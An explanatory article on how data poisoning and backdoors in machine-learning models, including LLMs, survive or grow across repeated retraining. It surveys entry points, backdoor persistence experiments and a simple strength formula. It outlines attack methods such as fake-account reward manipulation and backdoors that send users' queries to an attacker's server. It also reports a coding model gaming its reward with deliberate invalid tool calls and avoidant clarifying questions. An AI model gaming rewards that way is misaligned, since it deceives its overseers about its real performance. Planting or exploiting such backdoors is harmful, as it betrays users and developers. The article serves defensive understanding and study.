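# How data poisoning can compound when a deployed model is retrained again and again

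## What does it mean for poisoning to compound?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes or adds training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In the textbook version, a developer gathers data, trains a model once and releases it. But developers retrain many deployed models every few months, or even every few hours, on fresh data from the web, from users or from the output of other models. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data.

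When a model is retrained, the effect of earlier poison may fade, persist at the same strength, or build up as the attacker adds more. A worse possibility is that the poisoned model helps produce its successor's training data, so the planted behaviour grows with no further work from the attacker. Papers sometimes use words like "amplify" for several of these cases. Only growth without further work from the attacker compounds the way interest does, and it calls for a different response from the developer.

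### Models, poison and triggers

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model makes few errors on a set of examples. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, first goes through pretraining, in which it learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset that adapts the model to a particular job. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a scoring rule, the reward, rates each one. Training then shifts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more common.

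Attackers can target any of these stages. In 2006, researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, identifies this as the first known poisoning attack. Such an attack makes a system perform worse overall, and its owner can usually see the drop in the performance figures.

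A backdoor is harder to detect. It is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 demonstration described in the same taxonomy, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to link the patch with that class and put any image with the patch into it. It classified images without the patch normally, so a test on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor.

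Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker planted. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tests a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger, and measures ASR as the percentage of triggered texts in which the language changes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang et al., 2026) gives a general definition. ASR is the probability that the model's answer to T(x) falls within the set of behaviours the attacker wanted, where x is a random test input and T(x) is that input with the trigger added.

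### Retraining rounds

A retraining round is one cycle of collecting data, updating the model and deploying the result. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, completes a round for its model Composer in about five hours, which is unusually fast. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new checkpoint and deploys it.

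Retraining deployed models on new data is older than chatbots. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant, because the normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this lets an attacker imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, so that the detector later misses the real attack.

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of datasets, with each update starting from the previous model. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) expresses a large family of such methods as a single rule. In round t, the developer picks the new weights w(t) that minimise the sum of the model's error on the new data and a penalty for moving away from the old weights w(t−1). The penalty is meant to limit catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new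 training to overwrite what the model learned before.

A model can forget a backdoor like anything else it has learned, so forgetting works against the attacker, and some evidence suggests it can do so quickly. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three standard backdoors in the first of five image-recognition tasks. All three stopped working after the model had learned two or three more tasks. But developers deliberately try to prevent forgetting. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) noted that a method built to preserve what a model learned earlier also preserves what the attacker taught it.

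### Two ways for old poison to reach the next model

Instead of using continual learning, developers can discard the old weights and train a new model from scratch on all the data gathered so far. LLM developers have typically done this with web text, according to *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), but it is expensive. The paper used 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from 2013 to 2024, to compare a model updated every month with a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years. The best updating methods nearly matched the retrained series with 2.6 times less computation. In some settings, retraining from scratch is hardly an option. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, where the machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining on it repeatedly is often infeasible.

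Whether the developer updates the previous checkpoint or retrains from scratch determines where old poison remains between rounds. An updated checkpoint carries the poison forward in its weights, and deleting the bad examples from the archive afterwards doesn't remove it. Retraining from scratch discards the old weights, but the bad examples are still in the archive, and every new model trains on them until somebody finds them.

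A growing dataset may not dilute those examples enough to make them harmless. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor any of them, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Whether the attack succeeded depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the total. The researchers trained each model once, so this is indirect evidence about a dataset that grows from round to round, but it suggests that dilution is not a reliable defense.

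In practice the two routes mix. Developers commonly counter forgetting with replay, blending old data into each update. One scheme that Li and colleagues tested gives half of each month's training budget to the new month's data and splits the other half evenly among all earlier months. A hundred months later, the first month's data, including any poison in it, still takes up half a percent of the budget.

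Even a developer who trains only on "new" web data replays some old data. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report that only 30–40% of the addresses in their web snapshots had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest were pages that had been collected before, some changed and some not. A poisoned page that stays online could therefore turn up in one update after another.

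### A simple account of strength

The following formula is this reference's own illustration and comes from no published paper. Let s(t) be the strength of a backdoor after round t. Then:

s(t+1) = (retention + feedback gain) × s(t) + fresh dose

Retention is the fraction of the strength that survives one round of training, either because it persists in the weights or because the model relearns it from stored poison. The fresh dose is the poison that the attacker adds in that round. Feedback gain is the strength added because the poisoned model itself shaped the round's data or rewards, expressed as a fraction of the strength it already had. The sum inside the bracket almost entirely determines how the strength changes over repeated rounds, and we distinguish four outcomes.

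| Outcome | Bracket | Fresh dose | Strength over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Below 1 | None | Shrinks towards zero |
| Persisting | About 1 | None | Stays roughly where it was |
| Accumulating | Below 1 | Added every round | Climbs to a ceiling, where each dose only replaces what the round wears away |
| Compounding | Above 1 | None needed | Grows by a larger amount each round |

Suppose that each round of training wears away a tenth of a backdoor's strength, so that retention is 0.9, and that the model's influence on its own data puts back a fifth. The bracket is then 1.1. With no new poison at all, ten rounds multiply the strength by 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6. Take away the feedback and the same ten rounds leave only about a third of the original strength. At Cursor's fastest pace, ten rounds would take roughly two days. (Nobody has reported a bracket above 1 there.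 The comparison only shows how little calendar time "ten rounds" can mean.)

Accumulating and compounding backdoors behave differently once the attacker loses access. An accumulating backdoor needs a regular supply of poisoned data, so a developer who cuts off that supply can expect the backdoor to weaken. A compounding backdoor keeps getting stronger without the attacker, so the developer has to break the feedback loop or remove the backdoor from the model.

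*Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026), a paper about anomaly detectors for connected devices, argues that continual learning "amplifies" backdoors, partly because replay retrains the model on the old poisoned samples at every update.

In the terms above, that is high retention. The replayed samples preserve the backdoor, but the mechanism doesn't make a stronger backdoor produce more poison.

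Sanderson and colleagues demonstrated accumulation by poisoning an LLM's fine-tuning data and then its preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers. Small doses at both stages added up to a strong backdoor, even though the first dose seemed to vanish when the later training was clean. The experiment tested only two doses in one training pipeline, so the effect of further doses remains unknown.

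Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) demonstrated real feedback gain in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They planted in two LLMs a weak tendency to send users' questions to an outside server under the attacker's control. The server returned correct answers, so attempts that used it earned higher rewards, and RL on clean data strengthened the tendency. The models used the server on at most 0.2% of prompts before RL and on 40–98% of the prompts in the training set afterwards. The attacker added no poison to the RL data, although the server had to stay online. A similar loop can also arise without an attacker. In the "goblin" episode, OpenAI traced an odd behaviour in a deployed model to a reward signal that nobody had noticed. However, Lai and colleagues ran only one stage of RL, so their result does not establish that a second stage would strengthen the tendency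 further.

Feedback can also weaken the poisoning. If the planted behaviour annoys users and their complaints become low rewards, the gain is negative and retraining helps to remove the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues make a related argument that real users are stricter than a simulated test when a model learns to cheat its reward.

### Where the formula breaks down

Attack success rate (ASR) cannot exceed 100%, so a compounding backdoor has to level off. Near 100%, it becomes hard to tell apart from one that merely persists.

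The amount of poison often has to pass a threshold, too. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed where 250 worked. Lai and colleagues found that RL failed to amplify a backdoor planted with a lower share of poison. The bracket may be under 1 below such a threshold and well over 1 above it. The formula can't represent this change because its multiplier is fixed.

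It is safer to treat s as a hidden quantity that ASR measures imperfectly. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), ASR was low after poisoned pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which it would later work. ASR rose after clean fine-tuning taught it the format. Dividing the ASR after fine-tuning by the ASR before it would give a number far above 1, which someone might call compounding, when the fine-tuning had mainly made an existing backdoor visible.

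Retention is also not a fixed property of a backdoor. The closest published measurement is in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), which tracks ASR across two steps, clean fine-tuning and then clean RL. The developer's settings can greatly affect retention. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a backdoor kept an ASR of at least 99% through clean fine-tuning when each training step changed the weights only slightly. With larger steps, its final ASR ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on a second setting.

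The rate of decay can also change over time. Souly and colleagues compared backdoors that all began with nearly perfect ASR and then went through clean training. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Retention measured after a single round would have ranked the two in the wrong order, which is a good reason to distrust any forecast that predicts retention after ten rounds by raising one round's figure to the tenth power.

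The report next covers whether an attacker can reach the data of every round, since the fresh dose depends on this. It then covers retention, along with the experiments on clean training. The discussion of feedback gain comes after that and is the longest, because rewards, model-written data, users' choices and weakened data checks could each produce it.

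## How can an attacker reach the data of every retraining round?

To add new poisoned data in every retraining round, an attacker needs an entry point that stays open. Entry points differ in how often they are available and in how much control they give the attacker over the training inputs, the labels or rewards attached to them, and the timing.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | Does access recur? |
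|---|---|---|
| Conversations and ratings | Prompts, ratings and timing, while the model writes the answers | In every round that trains on them |
| Behavioural signals, such as accepted edits | The code or text around the model's work, and the reaction that becomes a reward | In every round, sometimes several times a day |
| Scraped web pages | The text and when it goes online | In every crawl that collects the page |
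| Public post-training datasets | Inputs and labels of the examples the attacker contributes | Whenever the developer reuses or updates the dataset |
| Third-party data suppliers | Possibly inputs, labels and ratings, from inside the supplier | As long as the attacker stays inside |
| Upstream checkpoints | The weights from which training starts | Once per new base model |

### Ratings as a public way in

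Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning and RL. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, an analysis of backdoors and national security, that an attacker usually needs an insider to poison post-training data, because most of it comes from private sources. But they make an exception for systems that learn from their users. Attackers could prompt a chatbot until it produced an answer they wanted, such as one with a subtle political bias, and give it a thumbs up. If the developer trained on the ratings, the model could gradually shift without anyone breaking into the company.

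The attacker can repeat this in every round because it requires only a user account. The main limit is that the model writes the answers, so the attacker has to get it to show a behaviour before upvoting it. The attacker also can't be sure that the developer will train on any particular conversation.

Banerjee and Aarne argue this without experimental evidence. Researchers have since tested poisoned ratings in laboratory experiments, which a later section on users' choices covers.

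### Accepted edits as rewards

A developer can also learn from what users do, without asking them to rate anything. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next code change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to deploy a new checkpoint and gather enough user reactions to train the next one.

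They explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore pays off only when p is above 25%. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.)

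The same arithmetic can roughly estimate what fake users could do, although Cursor doesn't use it that way. Suppose honest users accept a certain bad suggestion 10% of the time. Its expected reward is −0.15, so training makes it rarer. Now suppose a fraction *a* of its showings go to fake accounts, which always accept it. The acceptance rate becomes *a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), which passes 25% once *a* exceeds one sixth.

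An attacker would need an enormous number of accounts to reach one sixth for a common suggestion. But a backdoor's trigger can be a context in which no honest user ever works, so the attacker's reactions might be the only ones there. Such a rare context, however, contributes very little to an update that averages over a huge number of sessions. Cursor reports no test of which effect would be larger.

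### Cursor's loop for Composer

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson and colleagues described its five-hour loop, outlined earlier, in March 2026. Software in the user's editor records how the user responds to Composer's work, and Cursor uses those responses as rewards. Cursor tests each new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. Users typically give feedback within an hour of an edit, so a reaction can influence the deployed model on the same day.

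Cursor has a technical reason to retrain quickly, which is that this kind of RL works best on-policy, meaning that the model being trained is the same one that produced the data. Sessions with an old checkpoint soon stop being useful, so old poison has little chance to return from an archive, unlike in the replay schemes described earlier. A backdoor would have to survive in the weights or influence the sessions that the next checkpoint learns from.

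In a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, edits from the version trained on the user signal stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The developers say that the signal is noisy and that they need large batches of data to make progress. The noise would make it harder for a few hostile users to steer an update. The tests before release offer less protection, because they check for worse performance, and a backdoored model can perform normally until the trigger appears in its input.

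Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases, neither of them an attack, in which Composer learned to game its reward. In one, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Failing a task could earn a negative reward, but an invalid call earned nothing, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

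In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code it never wrote could not count against it. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward would have kept favoring questions however often Composer asked them, and the share of sessions with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

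These failures show how strongly production signals shape a model. Even a routine rule for discarding unusable data taught a deployed model to sabotage its own tool calls. An outsider who found a similar gap might be able to exploit it, although the authors describe no such attack. Cursor caught both problems because they changed behaviour that it was already monitoring. A backdoor that appeared only with a rare trigger would barely change an average such as the editing rate.

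### Has the loop changed since March?

In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, such as records of how programmers work with agents. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

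It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs, so the figure is best read as a description of March 2026. The company was still serving Composer 2.5 on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in the service, but it could have kept serving the model without retraining it further.

The Grok releases gave attackers a slower route. A session recorded in the Cursor editor can now enter the training data of a much broader model, so a poisoned session might affect more than one line of models. For Grok 4.6, Cursor also had Grok 4.5 rewrite the fine-tuning examples and used model-based checks to remove problematic ones. Both steps could affect how poison passes between model generations, which later sections discuss.

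### How unusual is such a fast loop?

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call their approach unusual. They write that most other LLM providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model only every few months. This is one company's description of its competitors, and it predates Composer's loop. Banerjee and Aarne assume that AI laboratories use feedback from users to improve their models, but in their argument about ratings they don't name one or say how often any laboratory trains on ratings.

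Cursor's two loops and its use of user data in Grok 4.5 are well documented. It is conjecture that other large chatbots already run something similar at comparable speed. A slower schedule would still give an attacker repeated access, but ten rounds would take two and a half years at one release every three months, compared with about two days at Composer's fastest pace. A developer with months between releases also has more time to inspect the data.

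### Pages on the open web

Anyone can publish a web page, and the attacker decides what it says and when it appears. After that, the attacker has no control and doesn't know whether the page will pass the developer's filters, whether the developer will select it for training, or whether it will have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call this a "spray and pray" operation.

An attacker can reach the data of many retraining rounds with very little work, because successive crawls often collect the same page. An attacker who can edit that page may also change the poison between crawls.

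Poisoned web text can affect a finished agent even if the attacker tampers with nothing else. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers pretrained three models from scratch, the largest with 4 billion weights, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line. When the trigger was present, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time.

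In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a tenth of a percent is ten billion tokens, which is a lot of text for an outsider to place. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or 50 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the share may be the wrong thing to measure, and the section on successive doses returns to how many samples an attacker needs. The experiment that tested these shares poisoned one pretraining run for each model, so it shows that an attacker can reach training data through the web, but not what happens over repeated crawls.

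### Datasets, suppliers and checkpoints

Developers also build on datasets and checkpoints that other people have made. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that using a poisoned version of either in a coding agent can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer.

A public post-training dataset gives an attacker more control than a web page does, because a contributor can write both the input and the model's answer and so target the planted behaviour directly. If a developer downloads the dataset once and mixes it into every update, each update repeats the same poison, much like replay. A developer who always fetches the newest version also gives the attacker a chance to add more.

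Paid suppliers could give an attacker similar control over labels and ratings, and a long contract would keep that access open. Most of the published argument concerns AI companies' own staff. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less carefully than web text, and point out that insiders can study the data filters and write poison that passes them. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a supplier's employees, but this is conjecture.

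An upstream checkpoint is a model that one organisation trains and another uses as its starting point. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on one such checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 is poisoned, but the example shows that even a company with its own rapid training loop may start from weights it didn't train.

An attacker can poison a checkpoint without using any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. The technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). This is tampering with weights rather than data poisoning, but a developer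 who continues training from such a checkpoint faces the same question of whether the backdoor will survive.

That developer might spot the problem, since Microsoft found that leading AI agents can detect the unusual edits. Banerjee and Aarne likewise consider direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned data, because the changes tend to leave traces. But their examples are cruder, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, and one of their methods compares the model with checkpoints saved during training. A company that downloads only the finished model may have nothing to compare it with. If the backdoor came from poisoned training data, there may be no suspicious edit to find.

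The attacker can use this route only when the developer adopts a new base model. Between adoptions, no new poison enters this way, so the attack depends on whether the effect of the earlier poisoning survives retraining.

### Attackers and attacks on record

Banerjee and Aarne judge that governments are the most likely to attack an AI model's integrity, since they have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging other technologies. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try. They think ordinary criminals are less likely to, because they can earn more from ransomware or from stealing a model. These ratings are based on judgment rather than counts of past attacks.

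An attacker can gain the access that poisoning needs by stealing login credentials. In November 2026, attackers got two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a software package for building AI agents, onto PyPI, the main public library of Python code. The releases stole credentials for cloud and software-building services whenever Python started, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026). "Poisoned" in that title refers to the software, not training data. But if a company keeps its training data behind such credentials, a thief could change the data in round after round of retraining until the company revoked the credentials.

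Data poisoning has also been reported outside the lab. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone and without access to DeepSeek's systems, placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese AI company used to train its R1 model. The text created a weakness that let users bypass the model's safety rules.

However, the R1 case involved poisoned public code and is not a confirmed attack on a production retraining loop. Cursor reports no such attack in its accounts of Tab and Composer, and Banerjee and Aarne cite none in their argument about ratings. This is only weak reassurance, because developers can report only the attacks they notice, and a successful backdoor stays hidden in normal use.

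## Does a backdoor survive later clean training?

If an attacker doesn't poison a retraining round, the backdoor has to survive that round's clean training. The retention term in the formula given earlier measures how much of it survives. Researchers have measured values from zero to about one, sometimes in the same model, and much of the difference comes from how the attacker planted the backdoor.

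In theory, a backdoor could either survive later clean training or fade. It might fade through catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so new training can change weights that the backdoor depends on. Clean data rarely trains the model to respond to the trigger, so this damage usually goes unrepaired.

But the trigger's absence from clean data also protects the backdoor. Training corrects errors, and a backdoor causes none on data without the trigger, so clean training can damage it only as a side effect of learning something else.

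A little calculus shows what the side effect depends on. Let L_c be the model's error on clean data, and let L_b be its error at the backdoor, meaning how far it is from doing what the attacker wants on triggered inputs. Each error has a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise that error fastest. Call the gradients g_c and g_b. A small step of clean training moves the weights against g_c, and to a first approximation:

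change in L_b ≈ −η (g_c · g_b)

Here η is the step size, and the dot product g_c · g_b is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, the step strengthens the backdoor as well as the clean skill. If the product is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the backdoor is unchanged. This holds only for a small step. A real round can have thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way.

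### What fading looks like

Guo and colleagues, who ran the test of three standard backdoors described earlier, also checked which parts of an image the classifier relied on. In the first of five tasks, they planted a small patch as the trigger, so that the model labelled a photo of a dog with the patch as a cat. At first, a heatmap showed that the most influential regions centred on the patch. As the model learned further tasks, those regions shifted to the dog's face and the model labelled the photo "dog" again.

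The heatmaps show individual photos, so they illustrate the fading but don't measure it. The three backdoors still had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 73–75% across all five tasks. But that average includes the early tasks, when the backdoors were new, and the researchers report a significant decline as the model kept learning.

The backdoor faded in this way even though the researchers, acting as the model's developers, used a method designed to prevent forgetting. Such methods can protect a backdoor, but they don't always.

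### How methods against forgetting can protect a backdoor

**Penalties on changing important weights.** Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a popular method of this type, trains the model to minimise:

error on the new data + λ Σ I_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the new value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after the previous task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. I_i is the weight's importance, which EWC estimates from how sharply a small change in that weight changes the error on the previous task. If the previous task's data contained poison, the weights that carry the backdoor may also get a high importance, and the penalty then makes later training less likely to change them.

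Guo and colleagues measured how much the weights of a small network moved as it learned five tasks on handwritten digits. The weights moved by an average of 3.93 under EWC, which penalizes weight changes, and 9.52 under A-GEM, a replay method without that penalty. Less movement generally preserves more of the old behaviour, including any the developer didn't want.

**Replay.** As noted earlier, replaying stored poison preserves a backdoor. Some developers cannot keep old data, often for privacy reasons, so they train a second model to generate imitations of it. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) describes one such method, deep generative replay. After T tasks, it gives the new data a weight of 1/T in the error and the imitations a weight of 1 − 1/T. By the tenth task, the imitations carry 90% of the weight. Whether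 they reproduce a trigger is part of a wider question about model-written data, which a later section covers.

In **distillation**, the developer trains the updated model to match the old model's outputs, usually including the probability it gave to each possible answer. If an input contains the trigger, the old model outputs the attacker's answer, and the new model learns it. On clean inputs the old model behaves normally, so matching its outputs doesn't teach the backdoor directly and can help preserve it only by limiting how far the new model drifts in general. The dog-and-cat model used distillation, and its backdoors faded anyway, which suggests that this indirect protection can be quite weak.

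Some image classifiers keep a large pretrained model frozen and learn only a pool of "prompts", which here are short lists of numbers that the system adds to the model's input, not text that a user types. For each image, the system picks the few prompts that match it best. If clean images seldom match a prompt, later training may change that prompt very little, so a backdoor that uses it could last a long time.

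### False memories, 2020–2022

The first studies of backdoors in continual learners described them as false memories. Umer and colleagues used EWC to train a small network on five digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They left the first task clean and poisoned 1% of the data in either the last four tasks, the last two, or only the last. Then they put the trigger on half of the first task's test images.

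Accuracy on those test images is normally about 98%. It fell to 69% after four poisoned tasks, 90% after two and 91% after one. Half of the images were clean, so accuracy on the triggered ones must have been roughly 39%, 83% and 85%.

This showed that poison in one task can affect inputs from another. The paper also concludes that the model will not forget the misinformation over time, but the experiment could not test that. In all three versions, the poisoning continued until the last task, so no clean training followed it.

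Umer and Polikar extended the work to colour photographs, to generative replay and to triggers that people can't see. They found that poisoning 1% of the data of a single task could be enough. They also separated three kinds of continual learning, and the differences matter for the later dispute about persistence:

- In task-incremental learning, the system tells the model which task each input belongs to, so the model only has to choose among that task's classes.
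- In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same while the inputs change.
- In class-incremental learning, new classes keep arriving, and the model has to choose among all of them without knowing the task. Umer and Polikar consider this the hardest kind and the most realistic.

### Hiding a backdoor in stable neurons

Guo and colleagues designed two attacks to survive where the standard ones had failed. In the "blind" attack, the attacker inserts malicious code into the developer's training software. The code adds triggers to some of the data and changes how the software calculates the model's error. Because it runs during every task, it poisons the model again each time, so a high attack success rate (ASR) at the end is little evidence that the model retained the backdoor from earlier tasks.

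The "latent" attack is a real test of retention because the attacker controls training on only one task, and the developer trains on every other task cleanly. The attacker ties the trigger to the neurons that matter most for that one task, expecting later training to change them little.

The researchers had some evidence for this theory. They compared 200 important neurons with 200 random ones while a model learned four more tasks. The weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36. Any two tasks also shared at most 6.4% of the neurons they relied on. When the researchers tied the trigger to random neurons instead, the attack started to fail as soon as the model learned its second task.

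The latent attack had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89–91%, depending on the network and the family of methods, across 36 combinations of six continual-learning methods, two network designs and three image datasets. The lowest ASR was 82%. In runs of five or ten tasks on handwritten digits, ASR fell by less than 2% per task on average. On a text classifier that learned ten tasks of sorting newsgroup posts, ASR averaged 93% and was 85% after the last task.

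So a backdoor can survive a fairly long series of clean updates. But the latent attacker has to change the training process itself, which requires much more power than only adding examples to a dataset. Of the entry points in the previous section, a supplier of poisoned checkpoints is the closest match. The attack also reduced ordinary accuracy by about 4–5% in most groups of tests, which a careful developer might notice.

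### Are the important neurons really stable?

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the assumption behind the latent attack. It reports that in class-incremental learning, the neurons most important to a task do not stay stable, and existing attacks become much weaker as the model learns more classes.

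Both results could be right, since Guo and colleagues tested task-based learning, in which a model only has to distinguish between classes within the same task. In class-incremental learning, it also has to distinguish new classes from old ones, so learning each new class could alter the weights that recognise the old ones, although this explanation is conjecture.

According to the ICML paper, class-incremental models keep old knowledge in their shallow layers, the ones that process the input first. The paper's attack, PBTO, exploits this by tying its trigger to those layers. The attacker trains a stand-in model on a series of similar tasks, records how its weights change, and searches for a single trigger that works at every point in the series. PBTO still had a high attack success rate at the end of training on every benchmark in the paper.

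This seems to conflict with another measurement by Guo and colleagues, who found that the earlier layers of their small digit network changed more than the later ones under five of the six methods. The two results may be compatible, because Guo and colleagues measured how much the weights moved, while the ICML paper looked for structure that stays the same as the weights move. Many weights in a layer can change without altering the features a backdoor depends on.

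### A backdoor in a pool of prompts

*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) reported a persistent, targeted backdoor attack in class-incremental learning before PBTO, so the ICML paper's claim that PBTO was the first needs qualification. The earlier backdoor lasted through up to 20 tasks. It targeted the prompt-based learners described above, whose main model stays frozen, so later training has less to overwrite.

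In the paper's scenario, several suppliers each provide images of different classes, and one supplier is the attacker. The attacker can't see the model, change any labels or touch the other suppliers' images. The attacker therefore trains a stand-in system on other data and keeps updating the stand-in's prompts while searching for a trigger, so the trigger has to work on prompts that are still changing, much as they will in the real system.

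The attacker poisoned 25 images, about 0.1% of the dataset, in the first task. The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) at the end of training for six prompt-based methods. When they divided the dataset's 200 classes into five tasks, the ASR was at least 98% for every method. With 20 tasks, it was still 94–99% for five methods but fell to 71% for the sixth, CODA-Prompt.

CODA-Prompt, the exception, blends all the prompts in its pool for every image, so prompts shaped by clean data always have some influence. Most of the other methods use only the prompts that best match the image. In one of the attacked systems, triggered images consistently matched one prompt best, and clean images matched that same prompt least. Clean training would rarely have used that prompt, which probably left the backdoor intact.

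The researchers also tested an older attack called Narcissus. On a dataset of bird photos, it started out about as strong as the newer attack, but its average attack success rate fell sharply over five tasks. The researchers used the same method for preventing forgetting with both attacks, so that method alone can't explain why the newer one persisted.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their optimised triggers on models that had never been poisoned, a check that matters for any attack with an optimised trigger. Some triggers fool even these clean models, just as carefully chosen noise can make a classifier misread an image. Such a trigger would appear to survive any amount of clean training, even though there was never a backdoor. With a common way of optimising the trigger, 34–97% of triggered images fooled clean models. After the researchers changed the optimisation, the figure fell to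 zero. Their high final ASR is therefore good evidence that the backdoor survived clean training.

### Repeated fine-tuning of language models

Developers who download an open language model often fine-tune it several times. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a backdoor planted before release. They used three small models, with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion weights. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer when the trigger appeared in a request to classify a film review as positive or negative.

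After planting the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each model on clean data in two stages. They first used examples of the same film-review task, as a developer might do to remove suspected poison. They then used mathematics and programming problems, and replayed some of the clean film reviews so that the model would not forget that task.

The researchers compared their own attack, P-Trojan, with an ordinary backdoor triggered by a string of rare tokens. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at each point.

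| Model size | Backdoor | After planting | After clean film reviews | After maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.5 billion | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 1 billion | Ordinary | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 billion | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 billion | Ordinary | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary backdoor weakened in all three models and practically disappeared from two. P-Trojan hardly weakened. A third backdoor, made by editing the weights directly, started with a lower attack success rate of 49–69% but still had 51–55% at the end.

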